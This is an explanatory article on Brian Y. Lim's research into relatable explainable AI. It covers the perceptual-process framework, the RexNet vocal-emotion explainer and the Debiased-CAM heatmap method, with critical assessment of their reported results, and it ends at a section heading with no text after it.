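# Brian Y. Lim on relatable and perceptually grounded AI explanations

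## What does Brian Lim mean by a relatable explanation?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model made a prediction. A model that recognises images or speech may contain millions of numbers, and nobody can tell why it made a decision by reading them. XAI methods instead show people a chart of the most influential factors, a set of if-then rules, a similar past case, or a picture with the important regions coloured in. Brian Y. Lim, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS), thinks most of these explanations are hard for ordinary people to use. He argues that explanations should be *relatable*, meaning that they tie a prediction to other concepts, concrete examples and familiar cues.

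Lim studied engineering physics at Cornell and earned a doctorate in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon in 2012. According to NUS Computing's *Brian Lim Youliang*, he leads the NUS Ubicomp Lab, which works on explainable AI and on computing built into everyday surroundings. Two papers from 2022 present his idea of relatable explanation. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2022) set out the theory and built RexNet, which explains the emotion it recognises in a voice. The paper won a Best Paper Award at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Wencan Zhang was Lim's doctoral student at the time. The second paper, written with Mariella Dimiccoli, a computer-vision researcher in Barcelona, presents Debiased-CAM, which corrects visual explanations of blurred, discoloured or dark images.

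Lim said in NUS Computing's *Explainable AI gets more human-centric* (2022) that many XAI techniques are "difficult to understand because they're far too technical". He compared existing explanations to geeks who talk in jargon, and said we should expect the same of AI as of human colleagues, who "can explain their thought processes relatably".

His lab had already tried to make explanations simpler. Two years earlier, NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* (2020) described COGAM, a method that counts the bars and bends in a chart as "visual chunks" and smooths some of them away to make the chart easier to read. Relatability is a different requirement, because a chart with three bars is easy to read but tells you little if you don't know what the bars measure.

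### Heatmaps and Grad-CAM

Lim's most frequent target is the heatmap, or saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a prediction. Heatmaps usually come from a convolutional neural network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s. The network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces an activation map, a coarse grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and filters in later layers respond to larger features, such as an ear. The final layers turn the last set of maps into one score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog".

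Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works backwards from one of those scores. It asks how much the score for class *c* would change if a given cell of a given activation map rose slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over all the cells of a map gives one weight for the whole map. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results together and keeps only the positive part:

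$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class *c*, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of activation map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, and $\alpha_k^c$ is the map's weight. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose one map peaks at 4 over a pointed ear and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while another peaks at 3 over a lolling tongue and has a weight of −0.5. If neither map responds to the other's region, the ear scores 2 and is highlighted, while the tongue scores −1.5, which ReLU changes to zero, so it is not highlighted. The result, $L^c$, is a class activation map, or CAM, which software stretches to the size of the image and overlays in colour.

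A CAM shows only which region mattered. If it highlights an ear, the viewer still has to work out what about the ear was important. Zhang and Lim add that some regions matter to every answer. A heatmap for a system that reads emotions from faces might highlight the eyes whether the face is happy or sad, which doesn't help the viewer tell the two apart. Heatmaps are even harder to interpret for sound, because sound is usually shown as a spectrogram, a plot of frequency against time that most people have never learned to read.

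### Why this, and what would have to differ?

Part of the trouble is that a heatmap gives information few people ask for. In a 2019 review of philosophy and psychology, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that people who want an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, often the one they had expected. The psychologist Denis Hilton had made much the same point in 1990. In this literature, what happened is called the "fact" and the alternative is called the "foil".

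A counterfactual question is slightly different, because the listener wants to know what would have to change for the foil to come true. If a system labels a voice happy and the listener expected sad, the listener could ask the contrastive question "Why happy and not sad?" A good answer might be that the voice is louder and higher-pitched than the same person's sad voice. The listener could also ask the counterfactual question "What would have made it sad?", and the answer could be a quieter, lower-pitched version of the recording that the system does label sad.

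Zhang and Lim observe that researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. One simple way to answer the contrastive question is to subtract the heatmap for "sad" from the heatmap for "happy", which shows where the *importance* differs. Zhang and Lim argue that people instead want to know which *features* of the voice would differ, and answering that requires a counterfactual. In work from 2009, Lim and Anind Dey had already sorted such questions into Why, Why Not and How To.

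Some evidence weighs against contrastive explanations. A CHI 2025 study by Lingqing Wang and colleagues tested how 87 people responded to AI explanations in everyday scenarios. According to a summary by AI-ALOE, a US institute for AI in adult education, comprehensibility mattered most to participants, and contrastivity often had negative effects. This need not contradict Miller, whose claim is about what people ask, not how they react to an explanation they may not have wanted. But designers can't assume that adding a contrast will improve an explanation.

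### The perceptual process

Zhang and Lim used psychology textbooks instead of user surveys to decide what an explanation should contain. The perceptual process is a three-stage account of how people make sense of what they see and hear: they select part of the input, organise it into meaningful pieces and interpret those pieces. The paper's example is a person looking at a picture of a cat and deciding that it is not a dog. The XAI Perceptual Processing Framework pairs each step with something an AI system could compute and show.

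| Stage | A person looking at the cat | What the AI shows |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Attends to the face and ignores the background | Contrastive saliency: a heatmap that plays down regions which also matter for "dog" |
| Organise | Recognises ears, eyes and a nose | Cues: named qualities of the highlighted parts |
| Interpret: recall | Calls to mind what cats and dogs look like | Counterfactual synthetic: a version of this input, altered so that it belongs to the other class |
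| Interpret: compare | Judges whether each part is closer to a cat's or a dog's | Contrastive cues: how each quality differs between the two versions |
| Interpret: categorise | Settles on the closer match | The predicted class |

For voices, Zhang and Lim cite research by Sonja Kotz and colleagues on emotional speech, which describes a similar sequence. A listener extracts acoustic features, detects relations among them, then matches the pattern to remembered knowledge about emotions.

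The framework is best read as a psychological argument for showing saliency maps, counterfactuals and contrastive explanations together, in a particular order. All three existed before 2022, and NUS Computing's feature describes Lim as realising that the perceptual steps could "represent and justify" them. The match with human perception is also looser than it looks in the table. People select before they recognise, but Grad-CAM needs a class score to start, so the machine has to produce a provisional answer before it can highlight anything.

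### Concepts, exemplars and cues

Zhang and Lim draw three requirements from the same literature. The explanation should relate the prediction to other *concepts*, so that "happy" is compared with "sad" or "surprised". It should relate the case to *exemplars*, because concepts are abstract and a concrete example gives people specific details. And it should relate the case and the exemplars through *cues*, since people would otherwise have to guess which of the many differences between them matter.

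The demand for exemplars draws on two rival theories of how people categorise things. According to prototype theory, we compare new animals with a summary, such as an average dog, which may look quite unlike the dog in front of us. According to exemplar theory, we remember particular dogs, which works badly when we meet something unlike any of them. Zhang and Lim take a solution from research on imagination, which holds that people can picture cases they have never met. With a counterfactual synthetic, people don't have to imagine the case themselves, because they hear the same voice speaking the same words, made to sound sad.

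The demand for cues rests on a finding that people judge similarity along dimensions such as size or pitch, rather than simply sensing an overall difference. Zhang and Lim distinguish two kinds of cue. Sensory cues are parts of the stimulus, such as the eyes in a face, and a heatmap can point to them. Semantic cues are named qualities, such as speaking rate. (This division is why the paper lists three requirements in one place and four criteria in another, where it counts saliency separately.) Semantic cues must have everyday names, which rules out "formant frequency", and the proportion of high-frequency energy in a voice becomes "shrillness".

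*Relatable Explanations*, an online demonstration of RexNet, lets a visitor play a clip that the system labels happy and pick another emotion to compare it with. The page then offers a recording in that other emotion and a short list of differences. The happy voice is shriller, louder, higher-pitched and faster, with fewer pauses. A bar marks the moments that counted most.

### Relatable is not the same as human-like

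Lim tends to combine two claims, that explanations should be easy to relate to and that the model itself should reason as people do. In the paper's words, the way the AI "thinks" should be "human-like to earn people's trust". He also holds that human-like models predict better.

An explanation can be relatable without revealing how a system reached its decision, because the system can produce the explanation without much regard to that process. The clearest example comes from Lim's later work. *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that learn to justify their actions from rationales written by human annotators. For example, annotators might look at a situation in a game and write down why someone would make a particular move. Their rationales are relatable, but the annotators reason independently of the machine. The paper quotes Upol Ehsan and colleagues,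 who developed the technique, as conceding that such a rationale does "not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". *iRULER* (Bai, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about large language models, warning that the reasoning a model writes before giving a score can sound plausible and still be unfaithful to what determined the score.

Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model actually does, is thus a third property, and it does not require human-like reasoning either. Another paper from the lab shows how the three come apart. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, borrow a method from estate agents, who value a house by starting from the known price of a similar one and adjusting for the differences. (The first author is Yifan Zhang, not Wencan.) Take a house worth 500,000 dollars that is 500 square feet smaller than the one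 for sale and three miles closer to the centre. At 20,000 dollars per thousand square feet and minus 5,000 per mile, the adjustments are plus 10,000 and minus 15,000, for an estimate of 495,000. (The paper prints 505,000, apparently a slip of sign.)

Fixed rates like these go wrong when the two houses are very different. The paper's method instead moves from one house to the other in small steps, ideally changing one attribute at a time, and fits the price at each step to the AI model's own predictions. Anyone who has bought a flat can follow the resulting explanation. In the paper's tests, the explanation was also more faithful than the same examples with fixed-rate adjustments or with none. The underlying model can still be any black box that predicts house prices, and doesn't have to be human-like.

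The second claim matters because a model that uses the cues it displays leaves less room for a gap between its explanation and its decision. RexNet partly does this, since differences in cues feed into its final prediction. But this argument rests on the model's design, so someone has to check it for each model. If nobody does, a relatable explanation may do harm. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Editable XAI* that explanations that only appear reasonable can lead people to trust a system too much and overlook its errors.

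### Relatable to whom?

Since 2022 the lab has moved from perception towards reasoning, and has begun to ask whose knowledge an explanation should relate to. *Diagrammatization* explains heart diagnoses with the murmur diagrams that doctors learn in training. The medical students who tried it preferred these diagrams to heatmaps, but a patient would probably find them as unfamiliar as a spectrogram. Even among the plainest formats, which one works best depends on the task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict a model's decisions using if-then rules, numerical weights or both. Weights helped most with decisions about wine and rules with decisions about mushrooms, and people found the rules harder to recall.

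In two of the lab's CHI 2026 papers, users do part of the work. In one, *iRULER*, a language model grades a piece of writing against a rubric, a table of criteria and quality levels that users can define themselves. They can then ask why the text got its level, why it didn't get a higher one, and how to reach it, which are Lim's three questions from 2009. The table is familiar and makes part of the judgement easy to check. With criteria weighted 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, anyone can work out the total of 56. But the language model still chooses each level, and its reasons could again be plausible but unfaithful.

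*Editable XAI* goes further by letting people rewrite the explanation, and the model changes to match. The researchers first gave 14 people a tool for writing decision rules about incomes, house prices and heart disease, and a set of guideline rules. The guideline rules were more accurate, but most participants preferred rules that "made sense" to them. One participant said, "The more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

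The main study, with 43 people, measured a benefit and a drawback of letting users edit the model's rules. On house prices, with the rules in view, participants who could only read them predicted the model's output correctly 61.9% of the time, against 89.6% for those who had edited them. Some of that gain may have come from the edits bringing the model closer to the user's own thinking, rather than from the user understanding the model. Editing also made the model less accurate on the kind of data it had first learned from. Across the three tasks, accuracy on that data was 78.9% with the rules left alone, 59.8% after people edited them by hand, and 69.9% when the system helped with the editing.

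## How does RexNet recognise an emotion in a voice and explain it?

Researchers developed most XAI methods for images, text and tables, where people can recognise the highlighted part by sight. People can't see sound, and Zhang and Lim consider spectrograms, which display it visually, too technical even for experts who aren't engineers.

RexNet (Relatable Explanation Network) still analyses a spectrogram, but the user never sees it. Zhang and Lim chose vocal emotion as their test case because judging it is an everyday task they could give to ordinary people.

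### The recordings and the base network

RexNet was trained on RAVDESS, a free collection of acted speech and song described in Livingstone and Russo (2018), *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. Twenty-four professional actors from Toronto, half of them women, spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight ways: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted. Since the words carry no emotion, only the delivery distinguishes one emotion from another.

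Zhang and Lim describe the collection as 7,356 audio clips, but that figure counts every file, including songs and silent videos. The collection has 1,440 sound-only speech clips, 60 from each actor. People often misidentify the emotion when they hear only a speaking voice. Livingstone and Russo asked 247 people to label the recordings, and those who heard only speech picked the intended emotion 58% of the time at normal intensity and 67% of the time when the actor expressed it strongly.

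The base network pads or trims each clip to three seconds and converts it to a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands, spaced to roughly match human hearing. It then processes the spectrogram as an image. Three convolutional blocks extract patterns, and two more layers turn them into a score for each of the eight emotions.

RexNet keeps this network as its first stage. Suppose an actor says the sentence about the kids angrily, and a listener thinks it sounds happy. The base network first guesses "angry". RexNet also saves the network's embedding of the clip and uses it again at the end. The embedding is a list of numbers from the second-to-last layer that summarises what the network has extracted.

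### Contrastive saliency

RexNet first works out which moments point to anger rather than happiness. It computes one Grad-CAM heatmap for "angry" and another for "happy", then plays down whatever the two have in common:

$$\varsigma^{y\gamma} = (1 - s^{\gamma}) \odot s^{y}$$

Here $s^y$ is the heatmap for the predicted emotion, $s^\gamma$ is the heatmap for the alternative, and $\odot$ means multiplying them cell by cell. Heatmap values range from 0 to 1. A region that scores 0.8 for angry and 0.7 for happy has a contrastive saliency of 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24. A region that scores 0.6 for angry and 0.1 for happy has a contrastive saliency of 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. The second region now ranks above the first, although it ranked below it in the ordinary heatmap for angry.

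Plain subtraction would also have reversed the order, giving 0.1 and 0.5, but it would score any region that matters equally to both emotions as zero, however much it matters. With multiplication, a region that scores 0.8 on both maps still scores 0.16, so the listener can see that the network used it. When the user has no particular alternative in mind, RexNet averages the discount $(1 - s^\gamma)$ over all seven other emotions and multiplies the angry heatmap by that average.

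To avoid showing a spectrogram, RexNet adds up the saliency across all frequencies at each moment and displays the total as a bar aligned with the words. This makes the explanation easier to read but removes the information about which frequencies mattered. The bar might show that "talking" was important, but the listener can't tell whether its pitch or its loudness was. RexNet also computes the saliency before making its final prediction, so the bar explains its initial prediction.

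### Counterfactual synthetic

The next module produces the same actor's voice saying the same words happily. Zhang and Lim used StarGAN-VC, a voice-conversion system that Hirokazu Kameoka and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them.

StarGAN-VC trains three networks together. The generator takes the angry clip and the label "happy" and produces a new clip. The discriminator scores how real the new clip sounds, and a classifier checks whether it belongs to the class "happy". A convincing happy clip in a stranger's voice could pass both checks, so the generator must also convert its happy clip back into an angry one, and training penalises every difference between the result and the original. The generator can only do this well if the happy version has kept the words and the speaker's identity.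 Because the result is compared with the original clip, the system can learn without matched pairs of recordings.

Zhang and Lim argue that clips are easier to compare when they are more alike. For example, on a measure of how different two clips sound, an angry and a happy recording from the archive might lie at distances of 9 and 11 from the clip in question. Most of that distance comes from differences other than emotion, such as the speaker. Angry and happy synthetic versions of the clip itself might lie at distances of 1 and 3. The gap is 2 in both cases, but 3 is three times as far as 1, while 11 is only about 1.2 times as far as 9. Zhang and Lim compare the ratios by their logarithms, which are 1.10 for the synthetic versions and 0.20 for the recordings.

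The argument holds only if synthesis removes differences unrelated to emotion. If it shrank both distances in proportion, from 9 and 11 to 0.9 and 1.1, the ratio would stay the same and the listener would gain nothing. Zhang and Lim present the idea as a conceptual illustration and did not measure how different their clips sounded to people.

### Contrastive cues

Once RexNet has an angry and a happy version, it measures six qualities of each. Zhang and Lim took these qualities from research by Patrik Juslin and Petri Laukka on how voices express emotion.

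| Cue | What RexNet measures | Angry compared with happy |
|---|---|---|
| Shrillness | Share of the sound's energy above 500 Hz | Higher |
| Loudness | Average amplitude | Higher |
| Average pitch | Mean of the fundamental frequency | Similar |
| Pitch range | Standard deviation of the fundamental frequency | Similar |
| Speaking rate | Words per second | Lower |
| Proportion of pauses | Pause time divided by total time | Higher |

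Simple formulas are enough for these six, but qualities such as "nasal" or "questioning" would require a network trained on examples that people have labelled.

The last column comes from statistics on the whole dataset. For each cue, Zhang and Lim fitted a model that estimates the effect of emotion while accounting for some actors being naturally louder or higher-pitched than others. They then tested every pair of emotions at a strict significance threshold of .005. They labelled significant differences "higher" or "lower" and everything else "similar". "Similar" means only that the data showed no reliable difference, so the two emotions may still sound different.

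These labels describe how angry and happy voices differ on average, but RexNet presents them as facts about a single clip. If an actor rushes through one angry take, the training label is still "lower speaking rate". RexNet's score on this task therefore measures how often it reproduces the typical pattern, which may well differ from what a listener hears in the clip.

RexNet then makes its final prediction of the emotion, using a small network that takes the numerical cue differences and the embeddings of the original clip and its counterfactual. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through that network to weight each cue by its contribution to the prediction. A second small network uses the cue differences, these weights and the embeddings to choose "higher", "similar" or "lower" for each cue.

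RexNet's prediction uses the numbers behind the words on the screen, not the words themselves. This is why Lim can say that RexNet reasons with the cues it shows. But the embeddings already contain enough information for a good guess, and the design doesn't prevent the final network from relying mostly on them.

### How accurate were the predictions and explanations?

Zhang and Lim trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. They also built a version of RexNet that replaced synthetic voices with counterfactual samples, which are real recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence in the other emotion.

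| Measure | Chance | Base network | RexNet, synthetic voices | RexNet, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial emotion correct | 12.5% | 75.7% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Final emotion correct | | | 78.5% | 77.4% |
| Cue relations correct | | | 71.9% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy lost without the regions in the ordinary heatmap | | | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy lost without the regions in the contrastive heatmap | | | 13.7% | 16.3% |
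| Comparison voice recognised as the intended emotion | 12.5% | | 30.7% | 75.7% |
| Comparison voice recognised as the same actor | 4.2% | | 60.2% | 96.2% |

To test the heatmaps, Zhang and Lim removed the regions that each one marked as important and recorded how much accuracy fell. Contrastive saliency did slightly worse, as expected, because it is designed to give less weight to regions important to every emotion. The test doesn't measure how well it separates one emotion from another, which is its purpose. Zhang and Lim also give no figure for removing random regions, so it is hard to judge whether a loss of 14 points is large.

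The synthetic voices were the weak part. A classifier recognised the actor 60.2% of the time but the intended emotion only 30.7% of the time. Real recordings would score 75.7% on emotion, which is the base network's accuracy. Zhang and Lim judged the synthetic voices too poor to use with people and played real recordings in their user studies instead, so those studies did not test one of RexNet's three kinds of explanation as designed.

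### Do models that think more like people predict better?

In NUS Computing's 2022 feature, Lim concluded from the rise in accuracy that a machine that thinks more like a human is more interpretable and "actually performs better". The 75.7% that RexNet beat was the score of Zhang and Lim's own base network, which the German AI institute appliedAI calls a "vanilla" convolutional network in its summary of the paper. The feature wrongly attributes that score to "state-of-the-art prediction techniques". Zhang and Lim write of extending their approach to state-of-the-art recognisers, which implies that they did not start from one.

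The gain is also small in absolute terms. If the test set was a fifth of the 1,440 speech clips, or 288 clips, 3.8 percentage points would be about eleven clips. Zhang and Lim report one score for each model and do not report how much scores varied between training runs.

A more serious problem for Lim's claim is that the gain appears before RexNet compares any voices or cues. Its initial guess is correct 79.5% of the time, and accuracy drops to 78.5% after the steps meant to resemble human perception. Zhang and Lim attribute the drop to the usual trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, which is close to the opposite of what Lim told NUS Computing. Final accuracy was slightly lower still, at 77.4%, when RexNet used real recordings for comparison instead of synthetic voices that mostly failed to convey the intended emotion. If the improvement came from comparing the voice with a remembered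 or imagined example, good examples should have worked better than bad ones.

Training must have improved the initial guess. RexNet learns several tasks at once, and errors on each task adjust the layers they share. Machine-learning researchers have long known that this can produce more general features, whether or not the tasks resemble anything people do. Altered voices can also help as extra training data, for reasons that don't depend on a theory of human perception. *CO-VADA* (2025) describes a method that converts emotional clips into other speakers' voices and adds them to the training set, so that a classifier relies less on who is speaking.

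Newer research gives Lim's idea mixed support. In *EmotionThinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a language model that accepts speech and trained it to detect pitch, speed, energy, intonation and stress, which people use as cues. Its accuracy at judging pitch rose from 25.7% to 75.1%, but this training alone raised its average accuracy at recognising emotions only from 50.8% to 52.6%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Rewarding correct answers in the required format raised accuracy to 62.9%, and adding a reward for well-grounded reasoning raised it to 68.9%. This is better evidence for Lim's idea than RexNet's own results, though the reasoning reward gave no gain when they applied it from the start of training.

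Results on one acted dataset are also a poor guide to other voices. In *Beyond saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) trained the same network design on two collections of acted speech. Its accuracy was 99.0% on the collection with two actresses and 63% on the one with 91 actors. Unscripted speech can be much harder. In *Acoustic Cue Alignment in Audio Language Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026) tested the model Audio Flamingo 3, giving it each recording and a description of its acoustic cues. It recognised 77.6% of emotions on average in acted English conversations with four possible labels, but only 26.9% when German children talked spontaneously to a robot and there were five labels.

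### Can software now produce the comparison voice?

Voice conversion has improved a great deal since 2022. In *Emotion-Aware Prefix*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted speech between five acted emotions, and a separate recogniser identified the intended emotion in 91.2% of the results, close to its 92.6% score on real recordings from the same collection. A newer relative of StarGAN-VC scored only 36.8% in the same test, which suggests that using a later version of RexNet's generator would not have been enough.

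But the new system needs a recording of the same speaker in the target emotion. An explanation system that had one could simply play it to the listener. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy falls to 54.0% without such a recording. They also tested on the ten speakers whose voices the system had learned from. Keeping a voice recognisable is harder when the speaker is new to the system. In listening tests of another method, *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) found lower ratings for speaker similarity for such speakers.

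General-purpose speech editors are even less reliable. *A Unified Neural Codec Language Model for Selective Editable Text to Speech* (2026) reports that the editor Step-Audio-EditX conveyed the intended emotion in 57.5% of cases on the easier of two tasks. Yang and colleagues measured 21.9% for the same editor in their own test.

Everyday speech adds another difficulty. In *TargetSEC*, Auga (2026) altered the emotion in podcast recordings by changing only arousal, which is how activated a speaker sounds. This could make a calm voice more agitated but couldn't reliably turn an angry voice into a happy one, because both are high in arousal. Ten listeners rated the results 2.98 out of 5 for naturalness. When they preferred the emotion from one of the two systems compared, they chose Auga's 55.4% of the time.

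The obstacle that Zhang and Lim met is therefore smaller, but it remains. Software can now produce a convincing comparison voice for a known speaker with suitable recordings, but a product such as a smart speaker would have to do it for anyone who talks to it. A counterfactual also has to convey the right emotion while leaving everything else unchanged. *SEmoEdit* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 cases that scores both requirements.

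### Explaining emotion recognition since RexNet

Zhang and Lim suggested future systems could attach cues to particular highlights, so that people learn what was important about each moment. Nasr and colleagues, who cite RexNet, do something close to this. Their method finds the five most important stretches of a clip, each 0.15 seconds long, and measures loudness, shrillness, pitch and other named qualities within them. The highlighted parts of angry clips were far louder than those of sad clips. But the angry highlights were lower in pitch than the angry clips as a whole, whereas the theory predicted they would be higher. The method also doesn't show whether the network used the loudness found there, and the researchers did not test the explanations on listeners.

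Other systems explain emotions in words. *VowelPrompt* (2026) converts the pitch, intensity and timing of each vowel into descriptions that a language model can read and refer to. EmotionThinker writes a paragraph about the speaker, the delivery and the words. For one sad clip, it cited low pitch, low energy and the stress on "hour" in a complaint about standing in line. Four reviewers gave its explanations 4.5 out of 5 for fluency and 3.7 for matching the audio. Like RexNet, both systems use cues that lay people can follow, but a paragraph about one clip doesn't give the listener a second voice to compare with the first.

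Fluent text also makes it harder to tell whether a model used the sound at all. *TRACE* (2026) notes that some audio models score about as well when researchers replace the recording with noise, and says that explanation in audio is still underexplored.

Tsangko and colleagues directly tested whether a model uses the acoustic cues it is given. They gave Audio Flamingo 3 a recording with short descriptions of six cues, then changed the descriptions but not the recording. On the acted English conversations, the model averaged 75.4% with no descriptions, 77.6% with correct ones and 75.8% when every description was the opposite of the truth. It made some use of the cues but relied mainly on the sound. RexNet could be tested the same way, by reversing the cue differences, keeping the embeddings and measuring how often the final emotion changes. Zhang and Lim report no such test, so it is unclear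 how much RexNet's decisions depend on the cues it shows.

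## How does Debiased-CAM correct heatmaps for degraded images, and what are they faithful to?

A heatmap laid over a photo can mislead people when the photo is blurred. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, give the example of a man holding a fish. An ordinary model's heatmap for the label "Fish" marks the fish in the sharp photo but the man in a blurred copy. Someone using the blurred photo's heatmap to check the model might reject a correct answer.

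Cameras produce blurred photos when they move or focus badly, and they produce orange or blue photos when someone sets the white balance wrongly. Outdoor scenes also darken every evening. Some blur is deliberate: Dimiccoli had worked in 2018 on blurring images from wearable cameras to protect the privacy of bystanders. (The paper calls all of these degradations "bias", in the engineer's sense of a systematic error, and does not mean social bias.)

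Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on degraded images generally improves its predictions but leaves its heatmaps displaced. Fine-tuning trains the model only to predict the right label, so the model can use any region that helps it do that.

### Training a network to match a heatmap

People can often recognise a blurred picture because they have seen many sharp ones. Zhang and colleagues wanted a network to benefit from sharp images in a similar way, and their training has four parts:

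1. They take clean, labelled images and make degraded copies.
2. They train an ordinary network on the clean images and compute its Grad-CAM heatmap for each one. This is the Unbiased-CAM.
3. They train a second network on the degraded copies. It must predict the label, and its own heatmap must match the Unbiased-CAM of the clean original.
4. They also make the second network estimate how degraded each image is, so that one network can handle many levels of blur.

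The first network produces the target heatmaps, so nobody has to draw them by hand. After training, the second network needs only the degraded photo to produce its own heatmap, which is the Debiased-CAM.

During training, the second network tries to minimise a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_y(y,\hat{y}) + \omega_M L_M(\tilde{M},\hat{M}) + \omega_b L_b(b,\hat{b})$$

The first part compares the true label $y$ with the predicted label $\hat{y}$. The second is the mean squared difference between the Unbiased-CAM $\tilde{M}$ and the network's own heatmap $\hat{M}$. The third is the squared difference between the true level of degradation $b$ and the network's estimate $\hat{b}$. The weights $\omega_M$ and $\omega_b$ set how much the second and third parts count relative to the first.

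The second part is difficult because software normally computes Grad-CAM outside the network, after training. A network learns by calculating how a small change to each of its internal numbers would change the loss, and it can't do this for a heatmap computed elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore rebuilt Grad-CAM as three fixed layers inside the network. One layer computes the gradients, the next averages them into weights, and the last combines the weighted activation maps. Heatmap errors can then pass back through these layers to the filters that produced the maps. A second input specifies which label to explain. A simpler version without these layers, which just added the heatmap error to the label loss, improved both predictions and heatmaps less.

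Suppose a heatmap has four cells, and the target has a 1 in the top-left cell and 0 everywhere else. If the network puts its 1 in the bottom-right cell instead, two cells are wrong by 1 and two are right, so the mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the finished heatmaps with a different measure, CAM Faithfulness. It is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between a heatmap and the Unbiased-CAM, and it runs from 1 for the same pattern to −1 for the opposite one. The misplaced hot spot scores −0.33. A hot spot in the correct corner at half strength would score 1, although its squared error is 0.0625, because the correlation depends on where the heat is and not on its overall strength. Zhang and colleagues chose correlation because it is closer to how people compare heatmaps.

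### Five tests on degraded images

Zhang and colleagues compared the ordinary model, the fine-tuned model and their own in five simulation studies.

| Images | Task | Degradation | Result of the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette: 13,395 photos in ten classes | Name the object | Blur | Gains up to 2.33 times (predictions) and 6.03 times (heatmaps) those from fine-tuning |
| NTCIR-12: 44,902 photos from wearable cameras | Name the activity | Blur | CAM Faithfulness up by as much as 229%, against under 44% for fine-tuning |
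| COCO: 123,287 photos | Write a caption | Blur | CAM Faithfulness up by as much as 224%, but low for every model |
| NTCIR-12 again | Name the activity | Orange or blue tint | Better predictions and heatmaps than the ordinary model |
| TransAttr: 4,584 outdoor photos | Recognise conditions such as snow | Darkness | Smallest decline in predictions and heatmaps |

Predictions and heatmaps got worse as the degradation increased, but they declined least with the new training. The multiples for ImageNette compare improvements, not final scores. For example, if fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.05, a gain 6.03 times as large would be about 0.30. Each multiple also comes from the blur level where the new method had its largest advantage.

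Debiased-CAM's results are weakest for image captioning. Even very slight blur made the ordinary model's heatmaps differ from the clean ones, and a 224% increase in their correlation, from 0.05, still reaches only 0.16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that captioning is a harder task, and that the heatmap error fades as it passes back through the many steps that generate the words.

The colour study gives the clearest evidence that good predictions don't guarantee a stable heatmap. A model fine-tuned on tinted photos predicted about as well as the ordinary model, but its heatmaps matched the clean ones less closely. Orange tints did more harm than blue ones, because they change the pixel values more.

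On ImageNette, a network that was trained on many levels of blur and estimated the level itself did only slightly worse than networks trained for one specific level. Training on many levels of tint even improved predictions for photos that had no tint.

Zhang and colleagues created all of the degradation artificially, blurring and tinting photos in software and simulating dusk by blending a day photo with a night photo of the same place. They expect real motion blur to have similar effects. In pilot tests, snow, fog and frost displaced heatmaps moderately, while random noise had little effect.

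That last finding doesn't hold everywhere. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) tested models that detect malaria in blood cell images, and found that heatmaps withstood blur fairly well but shifted substantially under severe noise. They suggest that blur preserves the parasite's coarse shape, which the models mostly rely on. In *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026), extreme noise also scattered two models' heatmaps from the face into the background. Which degradations need correcting seems to depend on the images and the model, so a developer would have to check each case.

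### Why would a better heatmap improve predictions?

The fine-tuned model and the Debiased-CAM model train on the same degraded images and labels, but the Debiased-CAM model also gets a map of where the useful part of the image lies. This map comes from a network that was given the sharp version, and it could help considerably when the photo is badly blurred.

Later research supports this explanation. *AR2* (Fuyuan Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) uses a very similar method without citing Debiased-CAM. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy to match the frozen copy's clean-image heatmaps on both clean and corrupted versions of the images. This alternates with ordinary training on labels. On CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of small corrupted images, the original network had an error score of 94.2. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 82.0, and AR2 reduced it to 30.4. On the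 harder CIFAR-100-C, the score was 73.2 for the original network, 69.2 with fine-tuning alone and 48.7 with AR2.

AR2 needs a separate network for each of 15 kinds of corruption, and it is meant to improve accuracy, not explanations. But the large gap between fine-tuning and AR2 makes it more believable that matching heatmaps changed how Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim's network handles an image.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

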